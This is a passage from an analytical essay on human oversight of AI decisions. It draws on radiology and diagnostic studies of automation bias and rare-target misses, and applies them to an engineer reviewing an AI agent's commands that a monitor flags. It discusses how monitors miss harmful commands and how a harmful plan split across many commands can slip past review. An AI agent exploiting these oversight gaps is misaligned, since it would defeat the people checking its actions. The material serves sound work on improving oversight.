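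The six radiologists knew they were in an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the two settings. But as Evans and colleagues point out, radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. Rarity may mainly change how readily people call something suspicious. Gur and colleagues found in a laboratory study that rarity did not affect how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones.

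Triage helps the reviewer here because it removes mostly harmless cases. The table uses counts from earlier sections to show how common cancer or harm is before and after triage. The studies count cancers differently, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

| | All cases | Deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, scores 1–5 cleared | 1 in 145 | 1 in 66 |
| Córdoba, scores 1–7 cleared | 1 in 124 | 1 in 47 |
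| US centre, threshold 0.05 | 1 in 132 | 1 in 90 |
| AI agent, 400 of 1,000 commands deferred | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 2,800 |

Cancer is more common in the deferred mammograms, but it still appears in only 1% to 2% of them, close to the prevalence at which Wolfe's volunteers missed the most targets. This casts doubt on the US estimate that a programme could clear 36% of exams without missing more cancers. That would require radiologists to find 23% of the cancers they used to miss in the deferred exams. In Evans and colleagues' study, making cancer about fifty times as common cut misses by 60%. Radiologists seem unlikely to get more than a third of that improvement when cancer is only 1.5 times as common, although having fewer exams to read might help too.

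When disease is more common, radiologists also raise more false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without being told the proportion. They marked 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women for recall, while the original radiologists had recalled 61% and 2% of the same women in ordinary screening. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because the readers were different people and had no earlier images to compare. Cancers would also make up less than half of any real deferred list, but recalls and detection rose together in Córdoba too.

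Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect a single reader of low-risk exams to shift the other way, missing more cancers and raising fewer false alarms. In the Norwegian counts, someone who read only exams scored 1 to 5 would see about one screen-detected cancer in 3,700 exams. PRAIM's radiologists read low-risk exams quickly, but there are still no good measurements of accuracy on a list of only such exams. The MASAI team is now running its software on the control group's exams to compare readers on low-risk and high-risk cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

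The engineer has a harder task than any of these radiologists because, even after triage, she sees a harmful command only about once a week. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. If the engineer also caught 27%, instead of the assumed 80%, reviewing a command in the second-lowest risk band would save an average of $0.54 instead of $1.60, less than the $1 cost of the review. Players have little at stake, so 27% isn't an estimate for engineers, but 80% could easily be too high.

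The company could plant known harmful commands among those she reviews, which would measure how many she catches and make harmful commands less rare. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use planted mammograms as a routine quality check. Four planted commands a day would raise the rate among her 400 to 1%, but Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of targets at that rate. Reaching 10% would require about 44 a day, which would take her 44 minutes to review and probably make her block more harmless commands.

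### Agreeing with the AI

A reviewer who looks carefully may still defer to the AI's opinion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

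| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. He therefore treats the results as proof that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it would in practice. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, since reviewers would have less reason to expect them.

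Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers assessed brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way.

In those scans, agreeing with the AI produced false alarms. An engineer who always agreed with the monitor would likewise block too many commands, because it sends her only the commands it flags as suspicious. She is more likely to let a harmful command through if she believes the agent's account of it or checks only the line the monitor highlighted.

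Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how people read mammograms when the AI misses a cancer or falsely marks a healthy exam. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy exams with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers recalled fewer of those women than they had alone.

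One possible reason is that the marks carried scores, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy exam with marks scoring 35% or less. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the exam without the AI, but only two did with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers (0.44 instead of 0.47). That change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, which suggests that the software affected readers' judgement more than how actively they searched. This was a pilot study with an unusually high number of AI errors, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting it.

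AI can still improve radiologists' overall accuracy even if they miss more of the cancers it fails to mark. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time on suspicious areas. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers. If radiologists' sensitivity on the unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points, their overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. A 3.6-point rise in sensitivity on the marked cancers would offset that.

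A screening programme can reasonably accept that tradeoff because it aims to find as many cancers as possible. But the tradeoff is bad if reviewers are meant to check the AI, because they get worse on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points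 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

A warning about the specific answer seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other language models rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors, which other models may detect more easily than a mistake that all the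 models tend to make. If the models shared a mistake, the light would be green and the physician might be more confident than before.

A human adviser can cause the same problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Adding a second engineer would therefore help less if she saw her colleague's verdict first. Like the first radiologist in Aberdeen, an engineer could record her decision on a command before she sees the monitor's highlights or the agent's justification. She would sometimes need longer to understand the command, but neither could influence her first decision.

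### Losing practice

Reviewers may also lose skill when software does part of their work. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors find more adenomas when AI marks suspicious spots. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

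Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after AI came into routine use. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed the procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

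This was an observational study, and the two groups of patients may have differed. Once AI was available, for example, doctors may have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest even if nobody had lost any skill. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. His search, updated in August 2026, found no replication of the Polish result, nor any other study that directly measured loss of skill. The result justifies looking for the effect elsewhere, but it can't show how large or lasting the effect is.

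Deferral might affect reviewers' skill differently from AI that marks every image. The reviewer still decides hard cases without help, but she sees fewer ordinary ones and may become less sure what normal looks like. Engineers who review an agent's code may also write less of their own. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) proposes borrowing remedies from aviation, including minimum unaided practice, regular measurement of clinicians' performance and training on simulated scenarios. An engineer could spend an hour a week reviewing a random set of commands without seeing any scores, which would also help audit cleared cases.

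### Can review be made to work?

Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely too much on clinicians to catch AI's mistakes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he thinks most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI. Better teaching will improve their expertise, but he expects automation bias to persist. For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles in checking AI. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test whether AI systems are safe with very little supervision, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use.

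Some failures support his argument because no one could detect them by reviewing individual cases. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors responding to alerts could not have counted these missed cases, because those patients never triggered an alert.

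Price's long-term plan is practical for narrow tasks. In a trial of 900 people, one AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease met its targets with no specialist checking its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. But nobody can run an equivalent trial for everything a general-purpose AI agent might do. Random audits also need people, who would be prone to the same lapses of attention.

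Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen agree that a clinician's presence isn't enough, but they would improve the conditions of review. In a comment in npj Digital Medicine, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build these conditions into how they buy, use and monitor AI so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

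The physicians in Pakistan met most of these four conditions. They had taken a course on AI, had 75 minutes for six cases and were free to ignore the recommendations, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The conditions are therefore probably necessary but not sufficient, unless "knowledge" means knowing when a particular answer is likely to be wrong. The traffic-light trial suggests that this kind of knowledge helps.

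An engineer who reviews an agent's commands has the authority to block any command that waits for her approval, and she can do so in practice because the command can't run until she decides. But she can't stop a command once it has been cleared. If a harmful plan is spread over twenty commands, several may have run before she recognises it.

Reviewing 400 commands at a minute each takes her six hours and 40 minutes, nearly her whole working day. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case. If the company also expects her to do other work, she will have to spend less than a minute on each command or let the agent wait.

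The engineer is more likely to lack knowledge than anything else she needs to review commands well. A radiologist can learn from biopsy results and from cancers found between screenings, but the engineer may never find out whether a command she approved did any harm. She also has to get to know a new version of the agent every couple of months. The company could tell her which planted commands she missed and which kinds the monitor tends to miss, but this feedback would cover only the harms the company already knows about.

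## Does deferral still help once the AI is more accurate than its reviewer?

AI systems keep improving, and reviewers often miss more than the deferral rule assumes, so an AI may become more accurate than the person checking it. Deferral can still improve accuracy at that point if the AI does worse than the reviewer on some kinds of case and defers those. The accuracy argument for deferral fails only if the AI is better on every group of cases that someone could identify in advance.

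Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, from photographs of the eye. Doctors got about 5.5% of the diagnoses wrong and the AI about 4%. When the AI decided some cases and doctors decided the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The AI made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, but its error rate was far above its average on a small group, which doctors could take over.

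Part of that gain came from extra effort on each deferred photograph. Doctors did the same total amount of reading, so several of them could look at each one. A company that defers fewer cases and also shrinks its review team would lose that part of the benefit.

### The gain over AI alone

Suppose an AI checks code changes for faults and defers some of them to an engineer. Its verdicts on the changes it keeps are the same with or without her, so only the deferred changes affect the result:

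*gain over AI alone = share of cases deferred × (reviewer's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)*

The AI's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. In an invented example, the AI checks 1,000 changes a day and defers the 200 it is least sure about. The engineer judges 80% of those 200 correctly and would judge 85% of all 1,000 correctly. The table shows four successive versions of the AI.

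| AI version | Accuracy on the 800 it keeps | Accuracy on the 200 it defers | AI alone | With deferral | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 88.0% | 92.0% | +4.0 |
| 2 | 97% | 70% | 91.6% | 93.6% | +2.0 |
| 3 | 98% | 80% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0 |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 97.2% | 95.2% | −2.0 |

Version 1 is already more accurate than the engineer on average (88% against 85%), but deferring to her still raises accuracy by four percentage points. By version 3, her 200 reviews a day no longer improve accuracy, and with version 4 they cause 20 extra mistakes a day. Accuracy with deferral rises with every version, so a company that tracked only that figure wouldn't notice that its reviews had started to add mistakes.

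With version 4, the company should stop sending her these 200 changes as a group. If her time has value, it should have stopped earlier. But sending her some of them may still help. Suppose 20 of the 200 changes affect the billing system, which she built, and she is right about 18 of them while the AI is right about 14. Deferring to her on only those 20 would raise accuracy from 97.2% to 97.6%. Under the best rule, the company sends her nothing once there is no group of changes on which she is more accurate than the AI, or once nobody can tell which changes belong to such a group.

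### Finding the cases where the reviewer is better

Billing changes are easy to recognise, but in general a deferral system has to predict for each case whether the reviewer is more likely than the AI to be right. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that such a system minimises errors only if its estimates are fine enough to separate the cases where the reviewer is better from the rest. Separating them gets harder as the reviewer's expertise becomes more detailed, and the system may eventually have to model her knowledge so closely that her review is no longer needed.

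If the reviewer relies on information that the system doesn't have, it can't reliably find the cases where she would do better. The engineer in the earlier example knew that the company's lawyers wanted to keep some old logs. Suppose 100 deletion commands look alike to the monitor. The agent is right about 90 of them and the engineer would be right about 80. She knows something relevant about 20 of the commands and would be right about all of those, while the agent is right about 12. The monitor can't identify those 20, so its best choice is to defer none of the 100, and the agent makes eight mistakes that she would have prevented. More training on the same information wouldn't help. The company would have to give the monitor the missing information, such as a list of records that the lawyers want to keep.

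Following whichever of the AI and the reviewer is more confident can be less accurate than relying on either one alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that when one of them gives a 90% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" 90% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns their two probabilities into an answer, including averaging them, will in some settings be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, unless it practically always follows the same one.

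An invented set of 100 code changes shows how this can happen.

| Number of changes | AI's estimate that the change is faulty | Engineer's estimate | Actually faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 45 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Both are calibrated. Each rates 50 changes as 90% likely to be faulty, and 45 of those are. Each rates the other 50 as 40% likely to be faulty, and 20 of those are. Each alone judges 75 changes correctly. But whenever they disagree, the surer one is wrong, so following the surer one gets only 70 right. A company with records of past disagreements would notice this and follow the lower estimate, which gets 80 right.

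Peng and colleagues prove that knowing how confident a person and an AI each are doesn't guarantee a good combination of the two. They say collaboration can still work if the person's and the AI's errors are independent, which nobody can ensure, or if there is data on how the two perform on the same cases.

Such data can go out of date. Doku trained classifiers to recognise the cases that a film recommendation system got unusually wrong. On the training data, they ranked one of these cases above an ordinary one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new data with a different mix of cases, this fell to about 62%.

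### Deferral in breast and tuberculosis screening

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built a deferral system called CoDoC from records of this kind. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn in which score ranges the clinician was more reliable than the AI. For a new case, it uses only the AI's score and defers to the clinician if the score falls in one of those ranges.

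The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women in UK breast screening, 414 of whom had cancer within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| AI deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The AI did better than the first reader on both measures, but deferring about 15% of exams to that reader still cut recalls from 70 to 44 per 1,000 women. Together, the AI and the reader found almost as many cancers as the AI alone. By the gain formula, the reader must have been about 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the deferred exams.

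Women over 70 were one group in which readers did better than the AI, which raised more false alarms among them. CoDoC deferred more of their exams without being given anyone's age, so the AI's score must have carried some information about age.

CoDoC also improved slightly on the full UK procedure of double reading with arbitration. Deferring to that procedure gave a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% without AI, and needed about two-thirds less reading. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but these specificities imply about 20%.

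The tuberculosis results show where the gains from deferral end. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems had assessed the X-rays. The table compares specificity and sensitivity in percentage points.

| AI system | Specificity, AI minus radiologists | Change in specificity from deferring | Change in sensitivity from deferring |
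|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | +2.7 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| 3 | +0.3 | +5.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +5.5 | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| 5 | +6.7 | +2.6 | −1.0 |

Deferral improved the first three systems. With systems 4 and 5, it raised specificity but missed more tuberculosis, and the researchers found no overall improvement over the AI alone. They describe all five systems as significantly better than the radiologists, though at these thresholds systems 2 and 3 were barely ahead. Deferral didn't improve the two systems with the largest leads. The gain formula would predict this, but five systems are too few to establish a pattern.

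The researchers also checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped systems 4 and 5. They allowed the rule to defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still barely improved on the AI alone. This is stronger evidence than the failure of a single method, but it covers only rules based on the AI's score. A rule that also used the patient's age or the quality of the X-ray might have found cases where the radiologists were better.

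All these results come from stored records. The readers gave their opinions during ordinary work and might judge differently if they saw only deferred cases. The UK mammograms date from 2012 to 2015, and newer software may leave fewer exams on which the readers outperform it.

### When the person sees the AI's answer

Under CoDoC, either the AI's answer stands or the clinician decides without it, whereas in most experiments on people and AI, the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference relative to the usual spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

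| People with AI, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, crowdworkers identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 73% accurate. In a bird identification task where the AI was also 73% accurate, people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

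This is a good reason not to give a less accurate reviewer the final decision on every case. It is much weaker evidence about deferral, because in more than 95% of the combinations a person usually made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether dividing the work helps or harms.

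The AI systems in these experiments are now at least three years old, but newer research suggests that better AI isn't enough to make the combination of human and AI succeed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own even when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a radiologist who notices a shadow and then hears that the AI considers the scan suspicious may count the same shadow twice. If the person and the AI share little evidence, the combination does best at first, but the AI alone overtakes it as the AI improves. If they share most of their evidence, the combination is never the best choice. In the model, the AI alone always ends up performing best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better.

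*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies forecasts of real events. Combining human and AI forecasts does better than either alone only if their errors are related in the right way. Current models did not meet this condition by default, and prompts meant to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for the error correlation above which combining human and AI judgments by confidence can't help. The idea of such a limit is plausible, but the formula is exact only when both parties are close to guessing. If both are 80% accurate, it gives a limit of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. A company shouldn't use the formula to decide whether to keep its reviewers.

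### Splitting the work

One response is to divide cases between people and AI instead of having them judge every case together. Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports on a 2025 editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose separate roles for AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists reading with AI sometimes follow it too readily and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. He would rather route each case according to its characteristics. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes a version in which AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

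Assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist would prevent much of the automation bias described in the previous section, because the radiologist wouldn't see the AI's opinion. CoDoC's breast screening results suggest that this can also improve accuracy. But it is still difficult to decide which cases should go to whom, and the share that goes to people will shrink if the AI improves faster than they do.

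Rajpurkar and Topol are also waiting for general medical AI that can handle routine tasks and draft reports. "We're not there yet," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He expects the conversation to change once such systems can do the range of work a senior medical resident does.

### Keeping a less accurate reviewer

A less accurate reviewer can still help if her opinion supplements the AI's answer instead of replacing it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that handing a case over completely can waste information. One of its artificial tasks has four possible answers, and the AI and the expert each see a different feature of the case. If each feature rules out two of the answers, the AI and the expert are each right half the time, and so is any system that only passes cases between them. Someone who knew both features would always be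 right.

The engineer could still be useful with version 4 of the code checker, which was right on 180 of the 200 deferred changes while she was right on 160. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 52 changes, and she is right on only 16 of those. Always following her would therefore give 20 fewer correct verdicts than always following the AI. But suppose she overrides the AI only when she is sure it is wrong. If she does so on 15 changes and is right on 12 of them, the company gains nine correct verdicts a day, and accuracy across all changes rises from 97.2% to 98.1%. On a yes-or-no question, overrides improve accuracy whenever more than half of them are right, even if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer overall.

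Peng and colleagues' theorem has an exception for arrangements like this, in which one party normally decides and the other only corrects obvious errors. Their guarantee holds only if the person overriding is completely and justifiably certain, because even 95% confidence can be misleading once the other party's opinion is known. A company would therefore need to check how often its engineers' overrides are right.

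*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, similarly argues that people should accept a demonstrably reliable AI's answer by default, but that someone must be able to recognise reasons to set it aside, such as conflicting evidence or a question outside the AI's domain. The engineer who knows about the lawyers' request has such a reason. She can use it only if she sees the command before it runs, so this kind of review takes more time than showing her only the commands the monitor selects.

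When harm is rare, a second opinion can also make it much clearer whether an alarm is correct. Amin and colleagues give an example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags her, she has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. A second flag from a much weaker doctor, who flags half of the sick and 5% of the healthy, would still raise the chance from 6.5% to about 41%. If the doctor always agreed with the AI, the doctor's flag would leave the chance at 6.5%.

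The value of a weaker reviewer therefore depends on how much her errors differ from the AI's. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, testers blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The gap is probably too large to be chance, and suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

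A company can measure this overlap by having engineers judge a sample of cases before they see the AI's verdict, and recording who was right whenever they disagree. It would have to repeat this for each new version of the AI. If the AI's work becomes too complex for anyone at the company to establish who was right, it can no longer measure whether its reviewers improve accuracy.

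## What happens when deferral is tested on the work of overseeing AI?

Most of the evidence on whether a person can improve on a more accurate AI comes from medicine. Two larger studies have tested deferral on the task of judging what AI systems write or do. In the first, sending an AI's least confident verdicts to people raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. But in the second, which covered eight datasets, deferral did slightly worse on average than using people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

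### Fact-checking sentences written by AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind on a simple but realistic task, deciding whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer is true. The tests used 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

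An AI rater then checked the same sentences. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting faults, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs ended in "accurate", the AI's confidence in that answer was 0.91.

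The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of about five was right on 80.6%. An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote without explaining the difference, so the AI's lead over the vote may have been three points instead of seven.

Jain and colleagues deferred the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

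| | Sentences | AI right | People right | Right with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared (confidence above 0.62) | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,346 | 1,513 |
| Deferred (0.62 or lower) | 280 | 169 | 200 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 | 1,546 | 1,713 |

On the deferred sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. By the gain formula, deferral adds 280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% and yields about 30 more correct verdicts. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings and raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, so each extra correct verdict took roughly two hours of human work.

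The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences. They had no separate set to check it on, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular cut-off.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about by showing different parts of its output to separate groups of crowd workers. The table gives the average accuracy of individuals on the 280 deferred sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

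| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results and quotes helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when it was right, but led many people to repeat its mistakes when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also did significant harm when the AI was wrong. Another group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts and did about as well as people with no help.

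Paying people a bonus for accuracy raised their unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but they still did significantly worse on those sentences when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

For the engineer reviewing a command, the equivalent of search results and quotes would be a list of the tables the command would change, who last used them and when the company last backed them up. She wouldn't see the monitor's score or explanation. Quotes may suit deferred cases because the AI's conclusions are least reliable there, but the pages it found can still be useful.

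To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence-only test with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and overall accuracy with deferral reached 91.3%. This was the study's best result, but it may not be due entirely to the evidence, because people who had taken part in earlier tests could join this one.

A third wave of tests suggests that practice explains much of the improvement. By then, individuals working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences. Deferring to these practised raters gave 90.3% overall accuracy without help and 90.5% with search results and quotes, so the help no longer made a clear difference. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered individuals' accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tested an AI assistant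 only once, on new reviewers, could therefore keep using it after it had started to make them less accurate.

### Eight datasets and 260 combinations

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an October 2026 preprint by Shi, Christ and colleagues, tested a much wider range of oversight work. Rishub Jain, a first author of the DeepMind study, also led this one.

The researchers collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items required judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Others covered factual and cultural questions, reasoning puzzles, bias, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among three of the study's 416 crowd workers. The AI answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

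The next table compares people with Sonnet on all the items. The study reports the two totals and the two cells where only one side was right, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

| | People right | People wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| All | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

A system that always picked the right source when there was one would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. People also complemented the models better than the models complemented each other. On the held-out items, choosing perfectly between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9%, while choosing perfectly between people and either model would have reached at least 78.1%. This is a reason not to replace human reviewers with a second AI monitor just because it is equally accurate.

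No deferral rule came close to those ceilings. Shi and colleagues measured each model's confidence in four ways, rescaled the scores, and paired each model with people working alone or with AI help. One of their rules followed whichever side was more confident, and another sent a case to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling and pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of people alone and AI alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

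That comparison is fair but demanding, because the better source varies by dataset and a company would need labelled cases to identify it. Across all 3,163 held-out items, following the more confident side raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. The increase is statistically significant but less than a tenth of what a perfect choice between the two sides would have added.

### Why the results differ

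In the DeepMind test, people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the cases it was unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an intermediate study by some of the same researchers, found the reverse. It compared crowd workers with GPT-5-mini on a collection of 1,886 questions. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%, and deferral raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

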